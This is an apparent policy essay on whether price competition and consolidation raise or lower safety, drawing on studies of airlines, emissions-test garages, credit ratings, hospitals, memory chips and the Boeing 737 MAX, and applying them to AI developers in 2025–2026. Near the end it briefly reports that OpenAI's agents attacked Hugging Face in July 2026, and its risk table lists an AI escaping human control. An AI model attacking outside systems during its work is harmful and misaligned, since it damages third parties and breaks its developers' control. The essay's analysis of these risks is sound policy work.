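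Evidence on banks that received a rescue is less comforting. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), by Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, compared American banks that did and didn't get government money in the financial crisis. The rescued banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, but mostly within categories that regulators treated as equally safe. Their official capital ratios improved while their real risk of default rose. Officials chose which banks to help, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

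A rescued AI developer could similarly pass every required test while taking more risk in areas the tests don't cover. A government could reduce the temptation by making the owners take a heavy loss, as Hynix's creditors did in 2002, because owners who expect to lose nearly everything in a rescue have less reason to rely on one. But owners whose shares are nearly worthless also have little to lose by taking big risks before the rescue.

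### What carries over to AI developers

Rose's sample contains nearly 1,000 accidents, which was barely enough to detect an effect. To be reasonably sure of a 7% difference in accidents between two equally large groups of airlines, a researcher would need roughly 1,500 accidents in each group. Minor AI failures, such as wrong answers or leaked data, might be common enough to study this way. Catastrophic failures are too rare, so a price war could make them much more likely without anyone being able to measure the change.

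The less serious failures could serve as a warning, as incidents do in aviation, but only if developers report them. In Rose's data, international flights had 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights. Rose thinks this is at least partly because the US regulator knew less about what happened abroad. A developer's internal systems may be just as hard for a regulator to monitor, and a developer short of money has good reason not to report a failure that could deter investors.

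Safety may also deteriorate faster at AI developers than at airlines. A well-maintained aircraft stays fairly safe for some time after its owner cuts the maintenance budget. Old safety research keeps some of its value too, but models change every few months, and each new one has to be tested. If a developer cuts testing during a price war, its next model could already be more dangerous.

Firms in these studies also had strong reasons to limit the harm from safety cuts. Pilots are on board when an aircraft crashes, and injured workers cost their employer money. Federal safety rules covered both the airlines and the workplaces. Someone harmed by an AI agent's cyberattack may have no connection with the agent's developer, and the rules for developers are newer and weaker. AI developers could therefore cut safety spending further than the airline and workplace results suggest.

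However, profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest US airlines, and some AI developers are far larger than any airline. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines are inspected more closely or have easier access to money, so size helps an AI developer only if it brings one of those advantages. Google can fund its AI work with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI is also large, but it depends on outside investors to cover its losses, so in a price war it might behave more like the smaller airlines in Rose's study.

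## Whether rivals compete by improving safety or by cutting it

A firm with plenty of money may still cut safety to keep up with its rivals, or improve it to win their customers. Studies of how firms respond to extra rivals have found both. Which one happens seems to depend largely on who is paying, what they can see and whether they want safety.

### Customers who want leniency

The owner of an old car wants it to pass its emissions test, even if it pollutes. New York State licenses private garages to do the testing, and most of them also repair cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages from 2007 to 2010.

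A mechanic can cheat on an emissions test by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer or by testing a cleaner car of the same model. A garage that tests honestly can lose customers, since owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Servicing and repairing a single 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee brings in more than $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit.

About 93% of cars passed their tests. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by around 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after allowing for each car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars fail, this means that one more nearby rival leads a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. New York stations do about seven million tests a year and have 1.6 nearby rivals on average, so the effect would be 8,000 to 10,000 extra passes a year.

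Several comparisons suggest that garages were lenient because they feared losing customers. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby rivals at garages that test only their own city's or company's vehicles. Nearby rivals also had little effect on pass rates for cars built since 2001, whose tests are harder to fake, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, most of which close within two years, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

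Credit ratings are another service whose paying customers may prefer leniency. A rating estimates how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors use ratings for free, while the companies that issue the bonds pay for them and can borrow more cheaply if their ratings are high. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but another agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

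Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) looked for changes in the older agencies' ratings where competition had increased most. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When each firm is compared only with itself in other years, the figure falls to one in nine.

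The ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. Where Fitch had a small share, firms with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer, investment-grade rating, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given the agencies a reason to protect their reputations, as one would expect from Klein and Leffler's argument.

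Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. After allowing for unmeasured differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Evidence from other kinds of rating is mixed. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that new agencies rated complex securities more generously than the established ones, which may then have become more generous too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's raised their ratings of governments as Fitch gained share, but lowered them as another agency, DBRS, gained share. The emissions study is therefore much stronger evidence than the credit-rating studies that rivalry can lower standards.

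Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that competition among the agencies hasn't failed if its purpose is to serve the paying customer, since bond issuers wanted higher ratings and got them.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI developers may soon be in the same position as those bond issuers, now that the White House's SI Force has told them to hire outside auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor would presumably want a favourable report quickly. If many auditors compete for the work, a strict auditor could lose its contract to one that asks fewer questions.

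A shakeout could make auditors more financially dependent on each developer, even if the number of auditors stayed the same. An auditor that earns its income equally from six developers loses a sixth of it if one drops the auditor, but would lose a third if only three developers were left.

AI developers also have more control over their evaluators than most American companies have over rating agencies. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued corporate bonds in the US, using published accounts if the company won't pay, so a company can't escape a bad rating by going elsewhere. An outsider can test a released AI model without permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model or its internal safeguards. Issuers of complex securities have similar power, because they can avoid a rating by withholding information the agency needs.

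One solution is to charge the people who rely on the evaluations. Competition seems to improve the work of share analysts, whose pay comes indirectly from investors, though investors can also check analysts' forecasts much sooner than bond ratings, which makes bad work easier to spot. But rating agencies used to charge investors too. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share the ratings. AI evaluations would have the same problem, since the public benefits most if everyone can read them.

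A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

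This would probably work for AI too, but measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than measuring whether a model is dangerous. A second evaluator repeating an AI evaluation might honestly reach a different answer, so it would be harder to prove that the first evaluator had been lenient.

### Customers who want security

Customers usually want software makers to fix security flaws, since attackers could use the flaws against them. Customers can also see when each maker releases a fix, known as a patch.

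Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, studied how quickly software makers released patches for security flaws that several products shared. Competition from similar products led makers to release patches 52 days earlier on average, because users could compare makers and punish the slow ones. The risk that another maker would patch first and so reveal the flaw to attackers led them to release patches about 24 days earlier. A later version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), again found that direct rivals and makers in other markets affected the timing.

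A maker with 10% more sales also released its patch about 2.5 days sooner. If that relation holds for bigger differences, a maker that doubled its sales in a shakeout would release patches about 18 days sooner. But if it had no rivals left, it would lose the 52-day benefit of competition, so its extra size would make up for only about a third of the delay.

Free software may be different. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. An earlier version, using data from 2007 to 2016, found that browser makers responded to flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit was smaller if one maker was too dominant. Going from many rivals to a few might therefore help, but going from a few to one might not.

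### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

England has tried two kinds of competition between public hospitals. In the first, during the 1990s, hospitals bargained over prices with the local bodies that bought care for patients. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) found slightly higher death rates after heart attacks in places with more competition.

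*Competition and Quality*, a follow-up by Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), helps to explain why. Hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among heart-attack patients. Under pressure on price, they seem to have moved effort from care whose quality buyers could not easily see to reducing waiting times, which buyers could easily see.

In 2006, the government fixed the price hospitals received for each treatment and let patients choose among five hospitals, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains. Because prices were fixed, a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper.

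Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, used records from 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. They compared how outcomes changed in areas where patients had several hospitals within reach and areas where they had few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and treatment cost no more. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

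Critics object that heart-attack patients don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. Supporters of the research reply that heart-attack survival reflects how well the whole hospital is run, and that a hospital competing for other patients has reason to run everything better. That is plausible, but the studies still don't directly show that patients choose hospitals with higher survival rates.

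The reform also fixed prices and gave the choice to patients, who suffer if their care is bad, and either change could have produced the improvement. An AI price war looks more like the 1990s, because buyers bargain over price and can judge a model's speed much more easily than its behaviour in a rare emergency.

### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Airline passengers care a great deal about crashing, but airlines rarely claim to be safer than their rivals. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, finds this puzzling at first, because a safer, more expensive airline and a riskier, cheaper one should both be able to profit on the same route. The more they differed, the less they would have to compete on price.

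In Savage's model, a passenger chooses the safer airline if

value of avoiding a crash > difference in fare / difference in the chance of a crash

Suppose a passenger values avoiding a fatal crash at $10 million. From 2000 to 2007, the risk of dying was about 1 in 14 million per flight on airlines from rich countries such as Canada and Japan, and about 1 in 2 million on airlines from a middle group of countries that included Brazil and China. At that value, the passenger would pay only about $4 more for the safer flight. An airline would struggle to build a business on such a small premium, even if every passenger knew the figures.

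In practice, airlines don't compete on safety. Airlines of the same type in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records, because crashes are so rare and often involve bad luck. Even an airline's managers can't say exactly how much another week of pilot training improves safety. Advertising safety could also remind people of crashes and put them off flying, so an airline might mention only how experienced its mechanics are.

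A crash doesn't keep customers away for long. American airlines that had one lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's passengers. In Taiwan, the loss was about 22% a month for two and a half months, and other airlines' traffic fell by about 5%. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the loss for an average American jet airline at about $40 million. They also note that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record, which weakens another possible reward for being careful.

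If passengers can't recognise a safer airline, every airline has a reason to save money by doing the minimum. Savage notes that airlines haven't done this, possibly because passengers can still recognise a notoriously dangerous airline and avoid it. Regulation also sets a minimum standard. So safety stays high even though airlines mostly compete on fares and schedules.

Some AI developers promote their safety practices more openly than airlines do. But a customer comparing the risk of a rare disaster at two developers has even less evidence than a passenger comparing two airlines, because AI has no long public record of accidents.

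### How well the pattern holds

More rivals seem to improve safety when buyers can see it and would suffer without it, and to worsen it when buyers care mostly about price or the harm falls on someone else. Comparisons within one industry are more convincing, however, because a pattern across half a dozen industries is easy to find after the fact.

The New York garages provide the best such comparison, because having the same number of neighbours had no effect on stations with no customers to lose. In the ratings study, competition raised ratings most for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Deaths in English hospitals rose under one set of rules and fell under another, although those studies cover different decades.

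The garages also show that fixed prices aren't enough to make competition safe, so fixed prices alone don't explain the hospital results. New York State set the price of an emissions test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages competed on leniency instead. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else customers want, which was good care at the hospitals and a false test result at the garages.

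Some evidence suggests that competition can improve safety even when customers rarely hear about injuries. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer worker injuries. It also found that misconduct significantly hurt a firm's later performance only if the firm faced competitive pressure, perhaps because enough customers do find out and switch to a competitor. Firms in competitive markets may differ in other ways that could explain these results.

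The number of rivals can matter as well as what buyers want. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurance company ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that had previously had only one main rating agency. They conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. By that reasoning, shrinking from six firms to three would help reputation work, but shrinking further to one would help less.

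### Which AI risks rivalry reduces

The table applies the pattern to AI. Its last column is a judgment based on the other industries, because nobody has measured these effects for frontier developers.

| Risk | Can customers see it? | Who suffers? | Likely effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | Usually, by using the model | Mostly the customer | Safer |
| Leaks of customers' data | Sometimes, after an incident | The customer and its own clients | Probably safer |
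| Flattery and bad advice that users enjoy | Yes, but they may like it | The user, often later | Probably less safe |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Rarely | Mostly strangers | Less safe |
| An AI that escapes human control | Hardly at all | Potentially everyone | Less safe |

Competition should improve everyday reliability most, because customers soon notice mistakes and can switch developers. Losing half of the developers could make such mistakes more common, unless the survivors' larger sales gave them enough reason to keep improving, as in the example based on Tsoy's model.

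Safeguards against misuse are more like an emissions test. A security company may have a good reason to ask how an attack works. If the model refuses, the company may switch to a rival whose model answers. That gives the developer a reason to relax its safeguards, although doing so also helps criminals, whose victims had no say in the purchase.

Loss of control could hurt customers as much as anyone, but one customer's choice of developer barely changes the chance that it happens. Each customer therefore has little reason to pay more for a developer that is careful about it, even if they would all benefit from everyone doing so.

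A shakeout would reduce the pressure to be lenient, but perhaps not by much. In New York, a garage's first nearby rival had about three times the average effect on leniency, and each additional rival added less, until the effect levelled off at around the sixth. On that pattern, a garage that went from five rivals to two would keep a little over half of the extra leniency. AI developers differ from garages, but if three remained, a dissatisfied customer would still have two others to try.

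New rules could also change what customers want. If a bank were liable for attacks that criminals carried out through its AI agent, it would have reason to prefer a model with stronger safeguards. It would still need a way to identify that model, such as published results from an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid.

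## What the surviving firms spent on safety: memory chips and airliners

Two industries have already shrunk to a few large makers, as frontier AI would after a shakeout. DRAM has had three main makers since 2013. Large airliners have had two since 1997, when Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, leaving Airbus as its only big rival. In both industries, a serious flaw became known while the makers were earning good profits.

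No maker in either industry appears to publish a safety budget, so the best evidence is indirect: which flaws makers fixed, how long they took, and what else they spent their money on.

### How Rowhammer works

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every row of cells, about 30 times a second in DDR5, the current generation of standard memory. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This flaw is called Rowhammer.

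The flipped bit may belong to another program or the operating system. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that an attacker can use such flips to take control of a computer, access other people's data or crash the machine. The danger is greatest in cloud data centres, where unrelated customers share the same computer.

Rowhammer has become much worse as makers have packed cells closer together. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) reports that flipping a bit took 69,200 accesses in chips from 2010 to 2013 but only 4,800 in chips from 2019 and 2020. According to *From Fleet to Lab* (2026), an attacker can make up to 620,000 accesses to one section of a DDR5 chip between refreshes, about 130 times as many as it took to flip a bit in the chips from 2019 and 2020.

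### From the 2014 disclosure to the 2024 standard

Academic researchers made Rowhammer public in 2014. The makers responded by building a defence called target row refresh into DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The chip looks for rows that a program is reading unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Some versions count accesses, some sample them and some do both, according to *PVAC* (2026).

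Each maker kept its design secret, so customers had to trust that it worked. From 2020 on, researchers worked out how the designs behaved and bypassed them. *Loaded Dice* (2026) explains that these chips typically track only 4 to 28 of the many thousands of rows in each section. DDR5 added a second measure that gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when a section is busy.

In 2024 JEDEC, the body in which chipmakers and their customers agree on memory standards, added a much stronger defence to the DDR5 standard, called per-row activation counting. Each row has its own counter. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip alerts the processor's memory controller, which then gives the chip time to refresh the neighbouring rows. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) found that this can protect even a chip in which 20 accesses are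 enough to flip a bit. But the counting slows memory down, and an attacker could trigger alerts on purpose to slow the computer further. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) also cites successful attacks on badly built versions that deal with threatened rows in order of arrival.

The new standard came ten years after the disclosure, and chips that follow it take even longer to reach customers. When researchers at ETH Zürich and Google announced the Phoenix attack in September 2025, DDR5 systems still didn't support per-row counting, according to Google. The attack worked on 15 memory modules from SK hynix, then the largest DRAM maker, and took full control of a computer in less than two minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. The chips' built-in error correction didn't stop it, the ETH team told The Hacker News (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory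 is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the researchers used only one type of processor and one maker's memory. So their result doesn't show whether Samsung's or Micron's chips are any safer.

*ρHammer* (2025) has since revived the attack on recent Intel processors, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites a study that launched it from modern graphics processors.

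All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations, however. *ρHammer* observes that Rowhammer attacks haven't become as powerful over time as experts expected, and Google accepts that the makers' defences have made attacks harder. The makers did spend something on the problem, but they spent it on secret defences that turned out to be incomplete, and they took a decade to agree on a better one.

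### Why a commodity maker keeps its flaws secret

In *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022), Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues blame the way the industry sells memory. Because DRAM is a commodity, makers compete on cost per bit. Their advantage comes from how they design and make the chips, and they publish only what the standard requires. The standard covers speed and connections in detail but doesn't require a maker to publish how many accesses it takes to flip a bit.

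A computer maker that wanted to build its own defence would generally need three facts about a chip: how many accesses cause a bit to flip, how far the disturbance spreads, and which rows are physically next to each other. Memory makers don't officially provide any of them. Even customers that buy enormous quantities can't get such information through private agreements, according to Patel and colleagues. Google had to develop special test equipment with the engineering firm Antmicro to study the defences in DDR5 chips.

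Competition on cost also affects how makers use better technology. One standard measure of the delay in reading memory fell by about 2.7% a year until 2000, but by only 0.8% a year from then until 2015, while capacity kept growing quickly. When smaller circuits could have made chips faster, makers usually chose to fit in more memory instead. They presumably gave resistance to Rowhammer even lower priority than speed, since customers can at least measure speed.

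Patel and colleagues want makers to publish basic facts about chip layout and testing, and think this would cost them little, because researchers can already discover most of it. But the first maker to publish might still lose sales. If it announced that its chips could withstand 10,000 accesses, and its rivals said nothing about chips that could withstand only 5,000, customers would hear about a weakness only in the stronger chips. A standard that made every maker publish would remove that disadvantage, and Patel and colleagues propose one as a second step.

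### The makers' reasons for moving slowly

Memory makers have some good reasons for their slow response. If a chip costs $2.70 to make and sells for $3, a defence whose extra circuits add 3% to the cost uses up 8 cents of the 30-cent profit, or more than a quarter. A customer who can't tell whether the defence works has no reason to pay the extra 8 cents.

A chipmaker also can't stop shrinking its cells, because its cost per bit would soon be higher than its rivals'. It can't introduce per-row counting on its own either, since the processor has to be built to handle the chip's alerts. Changing a JEDEC standard requires agreement among chipmakers and customers, and Patel and colleagues say that politics and business goals can slow the process.

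Some customers may not want the stronger defence because of how much it currently slows their computers. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) puts the average slowdown at up to 10%. A data centre whose computers each did 10% less work would need about 11% more computers. An alternative design avoids much of the slowdown but can use over 10% more energy. A customer might reasonably accept a risk that nobody has yet exploited on a large scale, and would face the same choice if there were ten makers.

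### Whether having three makers caused the delay

The memory industry's concentration into three makers didn't create the Rowhammer flaw. Chips from 2010 to 2013 already had it, and for most of that time Elpida was still a separate company and the industry was in a price war.

The shakeout may have made the problem harder to fix. A dissatisfied customer had only two other large makers to try, and neither was any more open. With ten makers, one might have tried to win security-conscious customers by letting outsiders test its chips. But three makers should find it easier than ten to agree on a standard, though these three still took ten years.

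A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay very well. Memory makers were very profitable in 2015, the year after the disclosure, and could have paid for independent tests of their new defences, which researchers broke in 2020.

The most likely cause of the delay is that customers couldn't see how vulnerable the chips were, which left makers free to compete on cost. In the study of software patches, rivalry made companies fix shared flaws sooner, but customers there could see when each patch came out, whereas memory customers couldn't judge a secret defence until outsiders broke it. The stronger standard fits this explanation, because it followed four years of published attacks and Google, a large buyer, helped write it. But nobody can measure how much of the delay was due to concentration, because there was no DRAM industry with ten makers facing the same flaw after 2014 to compare with.

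### Boeing's race against one rival

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was planning to replace its 737 with a completely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 instead.

That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Within months, Boeing changed its mind and decided to put new engines on the 737, creating the 737 MAX. The new engines would cost about $3 billion, while a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion and taken longer. The main source for this history is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing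 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

With only two large airliner makers, an order lost by one usually goes to the other. American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the new model. Boeing's managers then kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Having one competitor instead of several evidently didn't relieve the time pressure at Boeing.

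The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could cause the aircraft to stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

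### What Boeing cut, delayed and hid

The table lists some of the decisions that the committee's staff documented.

| Year | What Boeing did | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics | Lower costs |
| 2013 | Rejected an engineer's request for a computer-based check on the airspeed reading | Cost, and the risk that pilots would need simulator training |
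| 2013 | Planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Less certification work and training |
| 2016 | Got the regulator's approval to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after approving a more powerful version | Pilots didn't know MCAS existed |
| 2017 | Put off fixing a warning that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree until 2020 | The warning didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft |

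Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required such training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might need the training. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents. No rule required it to tell the regulator, the airlines or their pilots, and the committee's staff found no evidence that it did.

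The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to do much of its checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Senior FAA officials also sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure regards this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. A manufacturer's home regulator may therefore be a poor substitute for the nuclear industry's demanding inspectors, especially if it has only one large manufacturer to regulate.

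Former employees told the committee that Boeing's priorities had shifted from engineering to finance after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". These accounts are only suggestive, because after a disaster people can easily exaggerate how good things used to be, and a company can become preoccupied with its share price without a merger. The evidence that the problem went beyond the MAX is better. After battery fires grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013, federal investigators found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that case too.

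### Research, buybacks and the cost of the crashes

Boeing was very profitable in the year of the first crash. The table uses figures from Boeing (2019), in its results for 2018.

| 2018 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $101.1 billion | 100% |
| Net profit | $10.5 billion | 10.3% |
| Research and development | $3.3 billion | 3.2% |
| Share buybacks | $9.0 billion | 8.9% |
| Dividends | $3.9 billion | 3.9% |

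Boeing spent almost three times as much on buying back its own shares as on research. From 2013 to 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on buybacks, according to the economist William Lazonick, whose work the committee's staff cite. Lazonick suggests this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing's board authorised another $20 billion of buybacks.

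Buybacks can't have made the tests that Boeing cancelled in 2012 unaffordable. Even at $500 an hour, the 2,000 hours of testing it cut would have cost $1 million, about as much as it spent on buybacks in an average hour of 2018. Research spending isn't a measure of safety spending, because it pays mainly for new products and the accounts don't list safety spending separately.

Boeing's managers were also under pressure, even though the company was profitable overall. By early 2015 it had lost more than $26 billion building 787s, on top of the cost of developing them, and it needed the MAX to be profitable. A division of a rich company can have a tight budget, as BP's Texas City refinery did. A surviving AI developer with a large profit could still press the team behind its next model to save money and release it on time.

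By January 2020, the MAX crisis had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. One charge cut its revenue for the second quarter of 2019 by $5.6 billion (Boeing, 2019). Revenue for the whole year fell 24% to $76.6 billion, and the company made a loss (Boeing, 2020). Its operations used $2.4 billion of cash, after bringing in $15.3 billion the year before.

These losses make Boeing's decisions look bad even for its shareholders. Avoiding simulator training protected at most about $400 million on the Southwest contract, so it wasn't worthwhile if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by just over two percentage points. The break-even point would be higher because other airlines also valued an aircraft that needed little retraining. Even so, Boeing's future profits should have given it a strong reason to be careful.

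One explanation is that the people in charge didn't know how large the risk was. The chief project engineer who approved the more powerful MCAS told the committee's staff that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the "catastrophic" test result. Managers who want to protect their firm's franchise value can't avoid a danger that nobody has told them about. An AI developer's safety team would need both enough money to run the tests and a way to get bad results to the people who decide on releases.

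Boeing's customers mostly stayed. The company's commercial aircraft orders fell about 8% during 2019, from nearly 5,900 to more than 5,400. Airlines already had contracts with Boeing, and there was only one other large maker to turn to. The grounding, which stopped Boeing from delivering the MAX, appears to have cost the company more than lost orders did, at least in the first year. In a market with so few sellers, regulators may have to penalize safety failures because customers can't.

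### Safer flying under the same two makers

Flying became much safer while Boeing and Airbus dominated the market. The committee's staff call the two MAX crashes extraordinary partly because aviation safety had improved so much over the previous two decades. Two makers competing for the same orders can therefore produce very safe aircraft, at least with help from airlines and regulators.

The two-maker market doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety, because US airlines' accident rate was already falling steadily in the decades before 1986, when there were more makers. Better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation have all helped since then. Investigators publish what they learn from each crash, so every maker can learn from a rival's mistake.

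The example of Airbus also makes it harder to blame the MAX's problems on the number of makers. Airbus competed in the same market for the same orders and had also put new engines on an old design. But its aircraft didn't need the same software fix, and Boeing had more catching up to do because Airbus had started first. A company's technical starting point and management can evidently matter as much as how many rivals it has.

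### How much two industries can prove

The memory makers and Boeing both had enough money to look harder for flaws, which customers couldn't see for themselves. Outsiders forced most of the improvement, though at very different points.

| | Memory chips | Large airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Large makers left | Three | Two |
| Information the makers kept back | How their defences worked and how easily bits flipped | MCAS and a worrying test result |
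| How outsiders exposed the flaw | Laboratory tests | Investigations after two crashes |
| Known harm | Demonstrated attacks | 346 deaths |
| Strongest pressure for change | Published attacks and a large customer | Worldwide grounding |

These cases show that profitable survivors don't always spend what safety requires. They can't show how often such firms fall short, because both industries attracted attention after something went wrong. An industry that shrank to three makers and quietly fixed its flaws would be less likely to prompt a congressional investigation or a series of security papers.

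Two industries would provide little evidence even if they had been chosen at random. The chance of finding that both neglected a serious hidden flaw would be 25% if half of all concentrated industries did so, and 81% if nine in ten did. A fairer test would take many industries that had shrunk to a few firms and compare their safety spending before and after with that of industries that hadn't shrunk. The memory and airliner makers' accounts don't provide the figures for even the first half of that comparison.

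Mistakes are also easier to correct in airliners than in memory chips. Regulators could ground every MAX within days, but nobody can recall all the vulnerable memory already in use. An AI developer that runs its own model can change or withdraw it even faster than airlines can ground an aircraft. Once it releases an open-weight model, however, it can't fix the copies that other people have already downloaded, just as memory makers can't recall all the chips they have sold.

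## What AI developers did about safety as prices fell

The evidence from memory-chip and airliner makers is about firms that have already survived a shakeout. The AI industry's record is a more direct test of what happens during a price war, but it covers less than two years, and the sharpest price cuts came only in September 2026.

| Date | What happened | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Looser |
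| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause and adds regular risk reports | Mixed |
| July 2026 | OpenAI restricts its own research models after its agents attack Hugging Face | Tighter |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | Tighter |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model with "critical" cyberattack ability | Riskier model, stronger safeguards |
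| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | Tighter |
| 21–22 September | xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic release cheaper models | Price cuts |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter |
| 23 October | Moonshot releases a model trained without cyberattack material | Tighter |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and describes new safety reviews | Tighter |

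Developers loosened their policies before the September price cuts and did most of the tightening within a few weeks of them. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked another company, which is a much more likely reason for the tightening than the price war.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for preventing severe harm from its models. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

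Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI also moved the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI from the framework to its other policies. But it added reports on how well its safeguards work, and it doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. The framework also requires safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities, and OpenAI applied that rule to Astra 16 months later.

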